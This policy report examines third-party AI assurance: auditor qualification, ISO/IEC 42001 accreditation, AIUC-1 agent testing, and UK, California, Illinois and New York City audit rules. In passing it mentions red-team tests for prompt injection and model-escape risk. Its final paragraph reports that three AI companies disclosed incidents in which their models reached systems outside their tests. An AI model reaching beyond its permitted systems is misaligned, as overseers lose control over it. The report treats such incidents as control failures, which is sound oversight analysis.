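These remedies mostly protect the people who rely on a report, such as the hospital, an investor or a regulator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. The Center gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

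A favourable report can help a developer sell its product, hold off new rules and defend itself if someone sues. Some proposals would also give audited developers legal protection from certain claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes no general position on such protection, but says that granting it broadly in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

An independent provider can still do little for patients if it measures the wrong thing. A developer and a hospital might agree to measure a triage tool's average accuracy, and a careful laboratory with no ties to either might confirm that it is 95%. Patients over 80 also need to know how accurate the tool is for people their age. Changing who pays the laboratory won't produce that figure unless someone who represents these patients helps set the criteria.

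Affected people may also have little recourse when assurance fails. A German woman with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the European Court of Justice. The court agreed that the notified body's work was meant to protect the people who use medical devices, but ruled that whether they could claim damages from the certifier depended on national law.

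## Competence: how assurance providers could be qualified and accredited

An honest laboratory with no ties to the developer can still be wrong about the triage tool if its staff choose a poor measure or don't understand emergency medicine. A hospital has little to help it judge whether a laboratory is competent. When the UK government published its roadmap in September 2025, no UKAS-accredited organisation certified people's AI assurance skills, and the technical standards for AI systems and their assessors were unfinished.

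### What the 38% figure counts

The government based its warning about harmful AI governance tools on the 38% figure from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the source of that figure, reviewed 18 tools in depth and found that seven, or about 39%, "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three contested measures.

Almost all of the 18 came from governments and international organisations, and many were guidance documents or questionnaires. They weren't a sample of what commercial assurance providers sell. One of the seven was the OECD's whole online catalogue of AI tools, which counted once although 15 of its entries featured contested measures. Another was a US Government Accountability Office framework, which counted because it mentions the software package AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider.

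The first contested measure is the four-fifths rule, from American employment guidance. It treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, so the recruitment tool, with an impact ratio of 0.67, would fail. The rule can mislead outside hiring. If the triage tool marked 40% of patients over 80 as urgent and 10% of those in their twenties, it would fail the rule, even though older patients are more often seriously ill. A tool that marked equal shares of two groups as urgent would pass, even if it missed twice as many dangerously ill patients in one of them.

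The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input, such as age or blood pressure, contributed to a model's output. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports Kaye and Dixon's concern that these methods typically explain a single decision. A sensible explanation of why one patient came first in the queue doesn't show how the model treats patients in general.

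The study is good evidence that official guidance sometimes points people towards measures that don't suit their purpose. Kaye and Dixon counted mentions of the measures, not their effects, so the study doesn't show that 38% of the tools on the market do harm. Even a document in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's series that warned about explanation methods also suggested using them. All three measures have proper uses, and a competent assessor would know when they apply.

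### Certifying people, methods or firms

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. It gave no prices for any of them, but it did describe where the costs and weaknesses lie:

| Route | What the customer would learn | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify individuals | This person has the right skills | Building courses, exams and a register | Nobody has settled what the profession includes |
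| Certify methods | This provider's bias audit, for example, follows a standard | Long approvals, with fees that small firms may not be able to afford | Approval fixes a method in place while best practice is still changing |
| Accredit firms | This firm can test, inspect or certify competently and impartially | An outside assessment of the firm's systems and work | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

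Individuals could qualify through professional certification, which usually involves training in a subject, or through registration, in which an authority checks their existing skills and experience against a professional standard. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has one framework for judging competence across the profession and recognises specialisms within it.

Certifying methods would give a customer more information about the work itself. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, uses the technical document ISO/IEC 24027 to standardise how it measures bias. If BSI and a competitor were both certified as following it, the hospital could compare their results more easily. But providers often combine several methods to suit one client, and certifying each method wouldn't show that the combination made sense. The government also worried that certificates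 would imply agreement on best practice where none exists.

The government illustrated the time and expense of approval with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In a 2021 survey, firms named the slow approval process as a major barrier. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out of the scheme because of the expense. If approving an AI assurance method took as long, a laboratory with a certified test for chatbots might wait a year before it could sell a certified version for AI agents. The comparison is imperfect because a Common Criteria certificate covers only one product, while a laboratory could spread the cost of one approved method across many clients.

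The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two routes. There was also some demand, since the computing body BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The choice is reasonable because a person who understands statistics and medical device law can learn a new testing method faster than a committee can approve it. But the government thought it was too early for a regulated profession and suggested starting with auditors, whose work is more established than other kinds of AI assurance.

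Qualifying individual auditors does not guarantee good audits. A qualified auditor may work for a firm that allows too little time for testing, or may sign off work by untrained colleagues. Arthur Andersen employed qualified accountants when it audited Enron. Approving firms is no guarantee either, since TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated body when it certified the breast implant maker PIP. Both approaches make incompetence less likely, but neither gives an assessor a reason to resist pressure from a client.

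### The skills AI auditors need

The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. They found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical requirements, and the sector in which the AI operates. Auditors have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

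Beyond that, people who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. For the triage tool, one auditor might have to get managers to explain why they overruled a safety concern, and another might have to work out why the model does worse on patients over 80. Both would need to know how an emergency department works.

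Groves and colleagues found similar agreement among their interviewees, who named technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience as the three areas of expertise an auditor needs. The interviewees disagreed about how much of each is necessary and who should certify it. Some also doubted that certification would make assessors' methods consistent enough to improve the results.

Few people are likely to have all the necessary skills. If one candidate in five were strong in each of the three areas, and these strengths were unrelated, only one in 125 would be strong in all three. A firm could more easily build a team from people with one or two strengths each. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate "tracks", which would suit such teams because a specialist in model testing could qualify without also training as a lawyer. The hospital would then have to check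 that the team as a whole had the skills to assess its tool.

There is no clear route into AI auditing. The research with the Turing Institute found that assurance providers train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Courses in cyber security, data science, internal audit and AI governance each teach some of what an auditor needs. Britain's occupational standards, which describe the skills for particular jobs, cover the individual skills but not the combination AI auditors need. "There's no university course for this," one practitioner says in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, describing the learning as "self-driven". In-house training probably favours large firms, and it leaves customers with no common qualification to look for.

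### Standards for AI management and for its certifiers

Some standards for assurance do exist, mostly for how organisations manage AI. A management system, in this sense, is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to run part of its work. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes three of the standards below, and the fourth covers bodies that certify people:

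| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An organisation that develops or uses AI | Leadership, risk management, operational controls, checks on performance, and improvement |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) | A body that certifies any kind of management system | Competence, impartiality and consistency |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | A body that certifies AI management systems | Extra requirements specific to AI, including technical competence |
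| ISO/IEC 17024 (2012) | A body that certifies individuals | How it runs its certification schemes |

The triage developer would apply to a certifier, which would assess the developer's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would assess the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

ISO/IEC 42006 is the newest of the four, published on 7 July 2025 according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Before then, certifiers had no AI-specific international standard for this work. Accreditation bodies elsewhere have also adopted it. India's national accreditation body, NABCB, checks certifiers' documents using its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that lists the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 beside the existing ones. A document review can show that a certifier has a rule about the expertise of its audit teams,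 but not that the teams are competent, so accreditation bodies also watch certifiers assess real clients.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 gives little information about how a particular model behaves. The certifier checks that the developer has a procedure for testing its tools, records the results and acts on problems. It doesn't run the triage tool on patient records, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer could meet every requirement whether its tool catches 88% or 95% of urgent patients. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so the hospital should check that it includes the team that builds the triage tool.

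The certificate still has some value. A developer that meets the standard should have someone responsible for monitoring the tool after launch, so it is more likely to notice if accuracy falls. The developer should also be able to tell a laboratory which version it has tested and what the tests found. But a buyer who sees "ISO certified" in an advertisement for an AI product could easily mistake the certificate for a test result.

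### UK accreditation in 2026

UKAS was still running a pilot when the government published its roadmap. Around that time, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and that 12 more were applying. Its assessors were observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for the standard, in addition to accreditation from the Dutch national body. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (March 2026) reports that ISOQAR followed. LRQA has gained it too, and all three were among the original seven. UKAS has since finished the pilot and now handles applications as part of its normal work.

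Individuals can now also earn an accredited qualification. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, to certify people who set up or audit management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) describes this as a world first for UKAS. The accreditation partly fills the gap the government identified a year earlier.

PECB's announcement refers to people "implementing and auditing AI systems", which is broader than the two qualifications cover. A PECB Lead Auditor has shown competence in auditing how an organisation manages AI, but not necessarily in designing a fair test of the triage tool, finding a hidden ability in a frontier model or judging whether a measure such as SHAP suits the question. UKAS accreditation has therefore advanced furthest in the part of assurance that resembles older management audits. The hospital can now find an accredited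 certifier for the developer's procedures, but it would have to judge for itself whether a laboratory can test the model.

### Joining a controls report to tests of AI agents

In the United States, companies have begun to combine SOC 2 reports with repeated technical tests of their AI agents. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls, such as limits on who can see customer data, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A "Type 2" report covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. The technical tests come from AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents run by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

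Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accountancy firms, has a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certificates for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with tests at least every quarter. Sensiba, an accountancy firm that audits for the scheme, says ISO/IEC 42001 covers high-level governance and AIUC-1 covers the security of the agents.

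An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The company first decides which agents to include, typically starting with those that act most independently, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies, documents and safeguards, and work with it to close them.

In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its aIQ Capture platform after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. A set of 900 random requests would have about a 9% chance of exposing a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests. Four quarterly rounds, each with 900 new requests, would raise that to about 30%. Deliberate attacks should be more likely than random requests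 to expose such a failure.

A controls report and quarterly tests together cover more than either does alone. The report might show that only authorised staff can change an agent's settings, and the tests might show what the agent does when someone tries to trick it. Quarterly tests also suit products that change often, whereas a yearly report could describe a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

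The scheme's own credentials are weaker. AIUC runs the technical tests, helps companies prepare for them and accredits the auditors, and no outside body such as UKAS oversees it. This raises the conflicts discussed in the previous section and leaves customers to trust AIUC's judgement of who is competent. The scheme also doesn't define "AI agent", so companies have a lot of freedom over what to submit. KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture but not the firm's other AI tools.

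Accountants can do poor assurance work too. *Performing an attest engagement*, in the Journal of Accountancy, includes a warning from American accountants that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports could reduce the reports' quality and objectivity. AICPA's long-established rules help, but they can't stop every firm from doing too little.

### The UK consortium

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, launched in June 2026 and led by BCS, is now responsible for the British plan for individual qualifications. Its other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

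It has three main tasks for that year:

- Write a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance.
- Set out the skills and competencies they need.
- Map the information that different kinds of assurance require.

The code would cover behaviour, independence and accountability. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* suggests that people will probably show they follow it by joining a professional register. A register would help enforce the code if members could be removed for breaking it, but anyone removed could still practise. The consortium also plans to recommend how British qualifications should fit with foreign ones and whether the profession should rely on certification or registration.

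The map of information should help clients who fear sharing too much and assessors who receive too little. A laboratory checking the triage tool for bias needs patient data and the tool's outputs, while an assessor reviewing the developer's governance may need only documents and interviews. Agreed lists would let both sides settle what will be shared before they sign a contract, and would make it easier to recognise when a client refuses to provide necessary information.

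The founding members know a lot about standards, measurement and professional bodies, but some also have an interest in the result, since BSI sells certification and UKAS accredits the firms that sell it. The founding members include no organisations of patients, workers or consumers, although the Ada Lovelace Institute researches the public interest in AI. Their absence matters for the skills framework because the Turing Institute research found that auditors must be able to judge AI's effects on society.

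There are few results so far. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, reports that work on all three tasks was under way, but that the sector still had no agreed competency framework, no clear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. No draft of the code of ethics seems to be public as of December 2026, but the consortium has until about the middle of 2027 to finish its first-year work.

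### The innovation fund

Assessors will need better tests as well as better training. The roadmap promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of assessing highly capable AI. The fund's first round was due to open for applications in spring 2026.

The clearest result so far is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for Britain's measurement standards. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the work at £10.5 million before tax, and the contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. The centre is to study how to measure AI systems, help companies develop and check new assurance tools, and share what it learns. DSIT awarded the contract without competition on the grounds that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative to NPL.

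A measurement institute is a sensible choice, because even accredited laboratories will disagree about the triage tool until someone establishes how to measure its accuracy. But the contract is worth about £2.6 million a year, which is modest for a field that ranges from hospital software to frontier AI.

It is less clear what happened to the money for everyone else. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract came out of the fund, only £500,000 would remain before tax. Including tax, the contract is worth £12.6 million, which is more than the fund. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in July, lists the fund as active but mentions no awards. In September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens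 for applications". Small assurance firms may get help from NPL, but there is no public sign yet that any has received a grant.

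## What happens when governments request or require outside assurance

Britain is trying to build an AI assurance profession before any law requires developers to use its services. American politicians have moved faster to create demand for assurance. In 2026, six AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, California passed two laws about who may assess AI, and Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of the largest frontier developers. New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023, so it is the only one of these places with results to examine.

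| Measure | Who must act, and by when | Who may assess | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, which must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not defined | A committee of the company's board | No penalty |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, which must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 | Organisations the agency designates | Whoever the client chooses | The assessor can lose its designation |
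| California AB 1405 | Auditors, who must register from 1 January 2029 | Registered auditors that meet independence rules | The audited company | The auditor can lose its registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2028 | An independent third party with relevant expertise | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools, since July 2023 | An independent auditor | The public, as a summary | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |

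### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, although the deadlines agreed in December list SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

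1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
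4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. By 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Semafor's report of the meeting, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord as "nonbinding".

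The auditor's deadline oddly comes a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor who starts in December may have only the company's existing policies as criteria, and the company will write the new standards itself. There is also no date by which the auditor has to finish.

The accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor, as Schellman's chief executive complained. It is only two pages long, and signatures fill one of them. Without a definition, Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture and OpenAI's with Goodfire might already fulfill the accord's promise. Nvidia and SpaceX may have to do more, since they weren't among the four companies that opened their internal models to METR for its Frontier Risk Report.

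The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. The task force began work in October with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no new regulatory requirements to enforce. A company that advertised an audit it never had might break existing consumer law, with or without the accord.

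The pledge could still have some effect. From 1 January, journalists can ask each company for its auditor's name, and a company without one will have to explain why. Directors who receive a critical report will also find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about a problem. But the published terms don't require a company to show the report to anyone outside, so the public may not learn what the auditor found.

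### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates an official status for assessors, called independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending or removing one. The agency must consider whether an applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, can explain how it measures risk and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from those companies, as long as the fee doesn't depend on its findings.

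Accounts of SB 813 differ, partly because legislators rewrote it several times. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would oversee AI, but the enacted text on the same page does not create one. The enacted law also states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but no organisation can become an IVO until the agency sets out how to apply.

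Earlier versions of the bill offered developers a much bigger incentive. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill originally let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have made a certificate valuable, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

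The enacted law leaves out that protection and treats a developer's audit against a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. If the triage tool missed a dangerously ill patient in California, its developer could cite such an audit as evidence of care, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the auditor never tested the tool on people of the patient's age. Failing to meet a standard under the law also doesn't make a developer liable by itself. Developers therefore have only a modest legal reason to use an IVO and face no legal penalty for ignoring the scheme.

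Legislators also dropped a plan for the state to write its own standards. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. Customers could have used these to tell an adequate system from an excellent one. The agency will instead look for suitable standards written by others, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

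Each IVO will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to publish what it found at any company. A customer could learn that an IVO uses a sensible test for bias without learning whether the triage tool passed it.

### California's register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors whether or not they are IVOs. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether the triage tool's developer follows a Californian law on automated decisions would therefore need to register, but a laboratory that only checks the tool's advertised 95% for a hospital might not.

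*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) includes several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or seek a job with the audited company during the audit. A person who left the company in the previous 12 months can't audit the work they were responsible for there. If the law had covered METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic would have had to step aside. An earlier version also banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them accept a job with the client the day after they finish.

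The audited company receives a signed report, which has to describe the audit's scope and results, any ways to fix deficiencies, and any important evidence the auditor couldn't obtain. Knowing what evidence was missing would help a reader judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion. But the law doesn't require the company to publish the report, so a hospital would have to ask for it.

An auditor registers by listing any relevant certifications, describing its services in up to 500 words and submitting its operating procedures. It doesn't have to pass an exam, and registration doesn't count as accreditation. The law requires the members of each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, which fits the advice to build mixed teams. The state will mostly learn that a team lacks those skills through complaints. It can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer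 the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to respond. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting the independence and reporting requirements, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them.

Fees for the register could be a problem for small firms. In August 2025, the state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If the final register cost the same and 50 auditors had to cover it entirely through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fees could be much lower, because the final version differs from the one the agency costed, and the law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require the agency to recover all of it.

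Virginia has taken a smaller step. Its HB 797 orders a study, so any duties for developers or assessors would need further legislation.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. Neither of the earlier states required an independent audit of compliance.

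In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later modifications, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Probably only a handful of companies meet both conditions. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power is not covered, and such models become more likely as training methods improve.

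Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The triage tool's errors would fall far outside this definition, even if they harmed many patients one at a time.

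A developer must hire an independent third party every year to check that it complies with the rules on frameworks and public reporting. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting technical experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. For example, if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, but the stake alone wouldn't stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI.

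The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important failures, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor must sign the report.

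The audit covers the company's procedures, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. If a framework commits the developer to one day of hacking tests before each release, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran them every time, even though one day may be far too short to find a dangerous ability. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer's reports on new models must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer could pass its compliance audit after very little outside testing.

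Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe the kind of material it removed and why. The law is less clear about the state's access than about the auditor's. It gives the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions", so they might see no more than the public does. But another clause exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain some.

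### What a breach would cost in Illinois

If a developer fails to have an audit, doesn't publish a required document or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act. An audit showing that a developer broke its framework therefore gives the Attorney General evidence for a case, unlike a critical report under the White House accord.

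The maximum penalties are small for these companies. The fine for skipping a first audit might be no more than the price of an AAL-2 audit. The fine for skipping the next could be three times as large, and a company could be fined for each of several violations. Bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine, because the public would see that the report was missing.

Illinois will make such gaps fairly easy to spot. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the published audits. A developer could stay off the list by not filing, but it would then face a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

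### Whether there are enough auditors

The Illinois law relies on a profession that barely exists. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", the accounting term for an established set of rules for auditing financial statements. No comparable rules exist for judging how a company controls the risk that its AI will help someone make a weapon. Only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

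The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, the same day that California's criteria for recognising competent assessors are due. California's register of auditors may not open until a year later, so the Illinois auditors will have to start without either. An audit firm could offer to do the work cheaply with a few junior staff and one hired expert, and the law gives the state no list of approved firms to compare it with.

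There are two good replies to this objection. First, the required audit is easier than a full safety assessment. Accountants already know how to check whether an organisation followed its own procedures, and they could hire technical specialists to help interpret the evidence. They would struggle much more if they had to certify that a model was safe. Second, assessors have few customers until someone requires their services. The Illinois legislature gave the market about 18 months between the law's signing and the start of the audit duty, slightly less than the two years proposed by one of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed.

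The first reports are still likely to vary widely in quality. That would be less damaging if each report described its methods clearly. The Illinois law requires auditors to explain how they worked and what kinds of information they reviewed, but redactions could remove some of that explanation from the public version.

### The federal draft

A draft federal bill includes a part on independent verification, but it hasn't become law. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on 10 September that federal AI legislation "remains stalled", even though Newsom and major AI companies were asking Congress for national standards. MLex expects other states to follow California in 2027.

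The accord signed later that month acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but it doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules if the federal standards for independent audits and incident reporting are equivalent. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also be breaking Illinois law. The accord almost certainly doesn't meet the state's conditions. California's agency must also try to avoid duplication by accepting suitable audits done for other purposes. These provisions should reduce the cost of complying with different states' rules if officials agree on which audits are equivalent.

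### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered AI tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor one, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

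In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices for candidates from 13.

The 95% of employers without reports did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a covered tool. If 100 of the 391 employers used one, the 18 reports would mean that 18% of them complied, but if only 18 did, all of them complied. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law or has nothing to report, a problem the researchers call "null compliance."

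They suggest that the low numbers may come from the discretion the law gives employers. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the AI's score and an interview equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to disclose or explain that decision.

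The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. An employer with a worse result could stop using the tool, which would be a success for the law. But it could also decide that the tool wasn't covered, or not publish the audit. Publishing a ratio of 0.67 would give evidence to any rejected candidate who wanted to sue.

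A second 2024 study, *Auditing Work*, by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, interviewed 16 experts on these audits. It found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and the companies that sell the tools, and that there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The study blames industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. It also argues that publishing results alone was never likely to protect applicants, because the law doesn't stop an employer from using a biased tool.

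### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints but received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. Many applicants also would not have known to complain, since an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to tell them that software ranked them.

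The department had also checked 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors couldn't call these definite violations because the law's scope is vague, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. The department either missed or didn't pursue many cases that another public body thought were worth investigating.

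By a rough calculation, the expected penalty for breaking the law was small. Each day that an employer uses a tool without an audit counts as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty for 260 working days is $500 for the first day plus $1,500 for each of the other 259, or $389,000. If 1,000 employers broke the law and only the two that attracted complaints paid this maximum, the average penalty would be $778 per employer. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but as long as complaints are so rare, the average will be small for any large number of offenders.

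New York's experience is a warning for the newer laws, though it doesn't show that compulsory audits fail in general. Illinois uses revenue and computing power to decide which developers need audits, which leaves them less room to argue that they are exempt. Its law also covers far fewer companies, so officials could check each one without waiting for complaints. However, the audits will be much harder to carry out, and the public will struggle to judge how much a redacted report leaves out. The White House accord defines an auditor as vaguely as New York's law does, and it has no penalties, while New York's law has small ones.

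### Who should set the terms

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms in almost the same words in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The argument for self-policing is that companies know their systems best and can change their controls faster than a legislature can change a law. The accord supports the point about speed, since it calls for auditors within about three months of signing, while the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The software industry group BSA adds that official schemes could favour particular methods and benchmarks before anyone knows which work best. It wanted California to establish where independent verification was necessary before regulating the organisations that might provide it.

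But the companies helped write their own promises. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped shape the accord and began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Three of the six signatories had also recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests. These companies deserve credit for the disclosures, but the incidents show that their internal controls had failed.

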